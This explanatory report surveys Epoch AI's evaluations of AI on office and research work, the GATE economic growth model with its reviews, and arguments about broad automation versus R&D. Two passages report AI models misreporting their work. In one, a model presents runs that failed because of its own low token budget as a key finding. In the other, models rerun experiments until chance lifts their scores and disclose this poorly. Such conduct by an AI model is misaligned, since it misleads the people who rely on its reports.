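Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. In all three benchmarks, a model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Employees usually have to find out what a client or manager wants, respond to feedback and take account of their company's policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models with high scores to bring a change like the recent one in programming, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

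How much time this saves depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a professional always gives the task to a model first, checks the result and starts again from scratch if it isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability p, and checking takes a fraction c of the time the task would normally need, the professional's average time falls to

c + (1 − p)

of the original. The model saves time only if p is greater than c. If checking takes a tenth of the normal time, a seven-hour task at GDPval's 74% success rate would take about two and a half hours. A 29-hour project would take nearly 31 hours at the Remote Labor Index's February score of 4%, and a little over 27 hours at 15.8%. These figures, calculated here, assume that the professional catches every failure and can salvage nothing from a failed attempt. They suggest one reason why scores can rise for some time without any effect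 on productivity.

OpenAI had a more ambitious purpose for GDPval. In Adamczewski's reading, the opening of its paper, *GDPval* (2025), presents the benchmark as a leading indicator of automation. The case for such an indicator is that productivity figures change only after companies have adopted AI and reorganised their work, so a test of what models can do could give earlier warning. The paper also analyses whether models under human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than unaided experts.

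Adamczewski thinks GDPval has not succeeded as a leading indicator, because productivity statistics do not seem to reflect its scores. That isn't decisive, since a leading indicator should move before the statistics do. But without a stated time lag, no statistic could ever disprove the claim that GDPval is a leading indicator. More fundamentally, Burnham thinks the name GDPval encouraged people to expect too much, and that success on it is evidence only that AI can do self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work.

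In its analysis of human oversight, OpenAI assumes that an expert still supervises the AI, which fits Burnham's narrower reading. Rising scores are therefore reasonable early evidence that professionals will delegate more of their reports and spreadsheets to AI, but much weaker evidence about how many professionals companies will need.

### Testing AI on Epoch's own work

To get closer to real work, Anson Ho tested AI on his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. The AI agents failed all of Ho's tasks, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

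Epoch has since expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, which test whether AI can do Epoch's work to the standard expected of its staff. In October 2026 Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. As Mantell and Stewart explain, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

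Epoch graded the results against a rubric of requirements that it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues caution that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the tasks.

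The remaining errors can be serious. In one research task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, instead of correcting the mistake. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed the finding. An error like this undermines the conclusion even if much of the other work is sound, so an average over rubric items can understate its severity.

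The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or infer a style from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Hong's follow-up of 17 November covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the ECI. None met the employee standard, so leading a general index of capability is not enough for a model to substitute for an Epoch employee.

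Hong and colleagues suggest that this kind of threshold could help explain the productivity paradox. Output that meets 65% of the requirements can be useful, but someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once AI can meet every requirement, people can hand over the task completely. Epoch has seen this with basic charts. It dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

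Dropping tasks that AI has mastered also holds down the average score. If Epoch had kept the chart task as a twelfth task, a simple average of 65% could have been as high as 68%. If Epoch keeps retiring mastered tasks, the number retired may become a better measure of progress than the score.

The results are weak evidence about other workplaces. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, going from complete failure to full marks on a single task would raise a model's simple average by nine points. Epoch's work also involves an unusual amount of research and data presentation. Its staff chose the tasks, set the standard and judged the results, and they may be especially critical of work that resembles their own. The test would be stronger if outside graders compared human and AI work without knowing which was which.

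The AI also had only one attempt at each task, a limit that Brand and Burnham had criticised in the three earlier benchmarks. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. But revision is a normal part of office work, so a first draft that needs changes isn't a failure. The reports are good evidence that AI could not yet do this work unsupervised, but they don't measure how much time it could save a supervisor who gave it feedback.

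### What Epoch observes directly

Epoch also tracks how people use AI outside tests, through polls, ChatGPT data and research papers. In October 2026 Stewart reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Polls are good for measuring adoption because they can cover every AI product at once. They are less useful for measuring productivity because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. Adamczewski cites METR's research on this problem, then gives his own very uncertain guess that AI doubles his speed when he builds benchmarks.

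Epoch's ChatGPT Usage explorer draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages, so it doesn't depend on people's memories. But it covers only one company's product, and counting messages gives a trivial question the same weight as one that saves a day's work. Message data also can't show whether the user would have done the task anyway, or whether the answer was any good.

Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models in their research papers almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They use language models for literature reviews, writing and coding, among other things. This is better evidence than any test score that AI has become part of scientific work, although some of the increase could come from scientists becoming more willing to disclose their use of it. It also does not show whether they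 are making more discoveries.

Burnham counts company revenue as evidence of real impact. Customers who keep paying for AI presumably think it is worth at least the price. But revenue leaves out the benefits to people who use free products, and it includes spending on trials that companies later abandon.

Falling prices make revenue harder to interpret. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If prices halve while revenue stays the same, customers are getting twice as much for their money, so the value of AI could grow even when revenue doesn't.

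Spending by AI companies is weaker evidence of value. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. An increase that large suggests that the company and its investors expect very high demand, but future sales will have to cover the cost. An AI company's accounts also do not record what its customers produce. If a law firm buys an AI service, the payment counts as revenue whether or not the firm's lawyers complete more work.

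## Economic models and arguments: GATE and the case for broad automation

Epoch built a simulation called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) to explore how AI could affect a whole economy. It released the model in March 2025 with a web tool that lets anyone change the settings. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and AI progress from its own equations instead of fixing them in advance.

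### How GATE works

GATE models a feedback loop between investment in AI and economic output. Investment pays for AI chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. The chips and algorithms determine "effective compute", which is the amount of calculation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Some effective compute is used for training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise a typical household's well-being over time.

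The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), treats human work as a continuous range of tasks, ordered from the easiest to the hardest for AI. The share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(C₁ / C₀)

where C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI, f₀ is the share automated at the start, C₀ is the compute at which further automation begins, and C₁ is the compute needed to automate everything. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore automates the same additional share of tasks. If 10% of tasks were automated at the start and C₁ were ten billion times C₀, each tenfold increase would add nine percentage points.

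A second equation combines the tasks into a single quantity of effective labour, T:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and digital workers do together, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of about 0.6. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output, so a vast supply of automated accounting can't make up for a shortage of builders.

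The table shows the most that effective labour could grow under that bottleneck, compared with an economy without automation, if AI supplied unlimited digital workers for the automated tasks. The figures are calculated here from the default ρ.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
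| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Adjustment costs slow the loop. Expanding a stock of ordinary capital K by an amount I in a year costs I + aI²/(2K), where a is one year by default. Adding 10% to the stock therefore costs 5% more than the capital itself, and doubling it costs 50% more. For computing hardware, the extra cost rises more steeply, by default with the fourth power of investment.

GATE's default run produces world economic growth of 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% a year requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

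They then switched on three optional frictions at once. Developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks, which is about the peak rate in East Asia in the twentieth century.

### The reviews and the 23% figure

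The economist Ben Golub gave GATE a largely favourable review, which Epoch AI published. He praised it for distinguishing better hardware, which helps only newly installed machines, from better software, which improves every machine at once. His main concern was that ρ is fixed. AI systems that now help experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ varied over time or between industries. He also wanted an analysis of how taxes, subsidies and the risks of AI would change the planner's results, and a clearer account of how the cost of running an AI model depends on its size.

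Two other economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper barely changed their estimate. Benzell pointed out that such growth would have to include people who mine by hand or clean houses, and that nobody could build the necessary robots in time. He also objected to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, because even if most tasks are fairly good substitutes for each other, the few that aren't would hold the economy back. He thought a simple adjustable saving rate would be more realistic than a planner who invests perfectly on behalf of the whole world.

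Epoch AI responds that GATE is a tool for exploring scenarios, and says in its documentation that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". That answers the complaint about the headline number, but Benzell also found that the most pessimistic settings the tool allowed still gave 10% growth in 2030, and a tool for exploring scenarios should be able to produce one with slow growth.

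The interface also makes the model look more precise than it is. Anson Ho, who helped calibrate GATE, wrote in an Epoch AI essay that it has more than forty parameters and that its add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. Fradkin found that changing one poorly known setting, the range of compute over which automation happens, delayed the surge by a year. He still thought GATE was useful for discussion between economists and technologists because it makes each side's assumptions explicit.

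The model's investment figures are as hard to believe as its growth figures. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the default run immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI, and Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Adding investor uncertainty and the research friction reduced investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, because automating work that now earns about $50 trillion a year would justify enormous spending. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation looks stronger, since the model lets software do physical work without robots.

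So far, growth has been nothing like GATE's default run. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Investment, one half of GATE's loop, is growing quickly, with new AI computing capacity doubling every nine months according to Bogaart and colleagues. The other half, the gain in output from automation, is still hard to detect.

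### The case for broad automation

GATE includes research on AI itself but holds all other technology constant, so in the model AI raises output by adding workers, not by inventing a better drug or battery. Many people expect the omitted channel, AI's contribution to other research, to matter most. In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Matthew Barnett, who contributed to it, argue that this channel is less important than AI leaders believe. The essay responds to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who all emphasise AI's effect on science.

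Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grew by about 0.8% a year. Official estimates credit private research and development (R&D) with 0.2 points of that. Public R&D is much smaller, but it appears to benefit the rest of the economy more, and Erdil and Barnett credit it with about as much. The total is

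0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 points, and 0.4 / 1.9 ≈ 21%

so R&D accounts for about a fifth of labour productivity growth. They attribute the rest of TFP growth to sources such as better management and learning on the job.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to earn most of its revenue, and produce most of its value, in ordinary work rather than in research. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, and a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Companies also have less reason to use AI for research because they capture only part of the value of their discoveries.

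One objection is that R&D causes some of the capital deepening, because better technology makes new equipment worth buying. In a standard growth model, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually raise labour productivity by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points. By this report's own calculation, that puts the share due to R&D at about 35%, which is well above a fifth but still a minority. Erdil and Barnett also consider that the official data may understate R&D. They say that even if R&D caused all TFP growth, the effect of R&D spending on output would be only about half that of labour.

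A deeper objection is that past shares may not predict an economy with automated research, because they come from a world in which researchers are scarce and expensive. If AI made a million capable researchers available at low cost, research could contribute far more than its historical share. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they reply that such a technology could also do most other jobs, and that those jobs would be worth more in total.

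That reply depends on research being hard to automate. They took 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, only one qualified. The others involved tasks such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They also asked GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that much of the work required physical presence or advanced computer use. They argue that by the time AI can do all this and coordinate long projects with other people, it will already have automated many routine jobs.

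Medical scientists are a favourable example for the argument because they do so much of their work in laboratories. The argument is much weaker for mathematicians and AI researchers, who can do nearly everything at a computer, and AI research is the field that matters most to people who expect AI to improve itself.

Both men later left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They now have a commercial interest in the view that automating ordinary jobs is the larger source of value, although anyone can check their calculations.

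### Compute as a limit on AI research

Erdil and Barnett make a separate argument about AI research. They think a "software-only singularity" would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. In such a singularity, AI finds better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If ideas and experiments are complements, progress slows once there are too few chips to test the ideas.

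A simple two-input version of GATE's task equation shows how this works. Let research speed be

S = (s × C^ρ + (1 − s) × R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is experimental compute, R is the amount of research effort and s is compute's initial share. All three of S, C and R start at 1. Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. If compute stays fixed while research effort grows without limit, R^ρ falls to zero and S approaches s^(1/ρ). The results below are calculated here and don't come from their essay.

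| Research effort | Research speed, compute share 0.5 | Research speed, compute share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 8.6 times |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times | 16.6 times |

These figures describe the speed of research, whereas Erdil and Barnett discuss the total gain in efficiency. They conclude that an elasticity of 0.7 would stop a software-only singularity before AI software became ten times as efficient. A fivefold increase in speed doesn't by itself imply a gain that small, because if ideas didn't get harder to find, it would produce five years of progress every year for as long as it lasted.

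The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.9 and a compute share of 0.5, it would be 512 times, and at an elasticity of 1 or above there would be no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research, and manufacturing is a distant comparison. They add that earlier automation of programming and laboratory work did not cause an explosion of discoveries. This makes a compute bottleneck plausible but doesn't show how severe it would be.

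### Evidence from 2026

Epoch has since tested whether AI can do a whole AI research project. In its InnovationEval, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best AI technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much the AI technique slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and they disclosed this poorly or not at all in their write-ups.

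Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper also fell short of its result, so implementing ideas seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that research takes more than reasoning. But InnovationEval has so far used only one technique, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. On eight AI research tasks, each model or human expert decided what to try, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

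This matters for the compute bottleneck because a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well gets twice as much out of the same chips. In the two-input formula, a 2.3-fold advantage would raise the ceiling from about 5 to nearly 12, if it carried over to research at the leading AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the leading models' compute efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before.

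Jaffe and Sherburn's other results are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones, so this result reflects what the tasks reward more than a gap between people and AI. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Real research rarely comes with a clear score, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises existing evaluations for covering only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

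Erdil and Barnett had also predicted that AI progress would come mainly from scaling up computing infrastructure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. That counts against Erdil and Barnett's prediction, but less against the bottleneck argument, because finding better algorithms also takes experiments. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

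Mathematics is the clearest exception to Erdil and Barnett's claim that AI will automate much ordinary work before it takes over research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This statement about the limits of algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s. Meanwhile, the best models met only 65% of the requirements in Hong and colleagues' tests of Epoch's office work. The exception still fits Erdil and Barnett's explanation of what makes research hard to automate, because pure mathematics needs neither laboratories nor large experiments.

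It also reveals little about where the money will come from, since a proof may have no commercial use for decades. Furman's estimates don't show this either, because productivity gains are still too small and uncertain to tell whether they come from research or from ordinary work. So far, AI's clearest effect on US output has come from building data centres.
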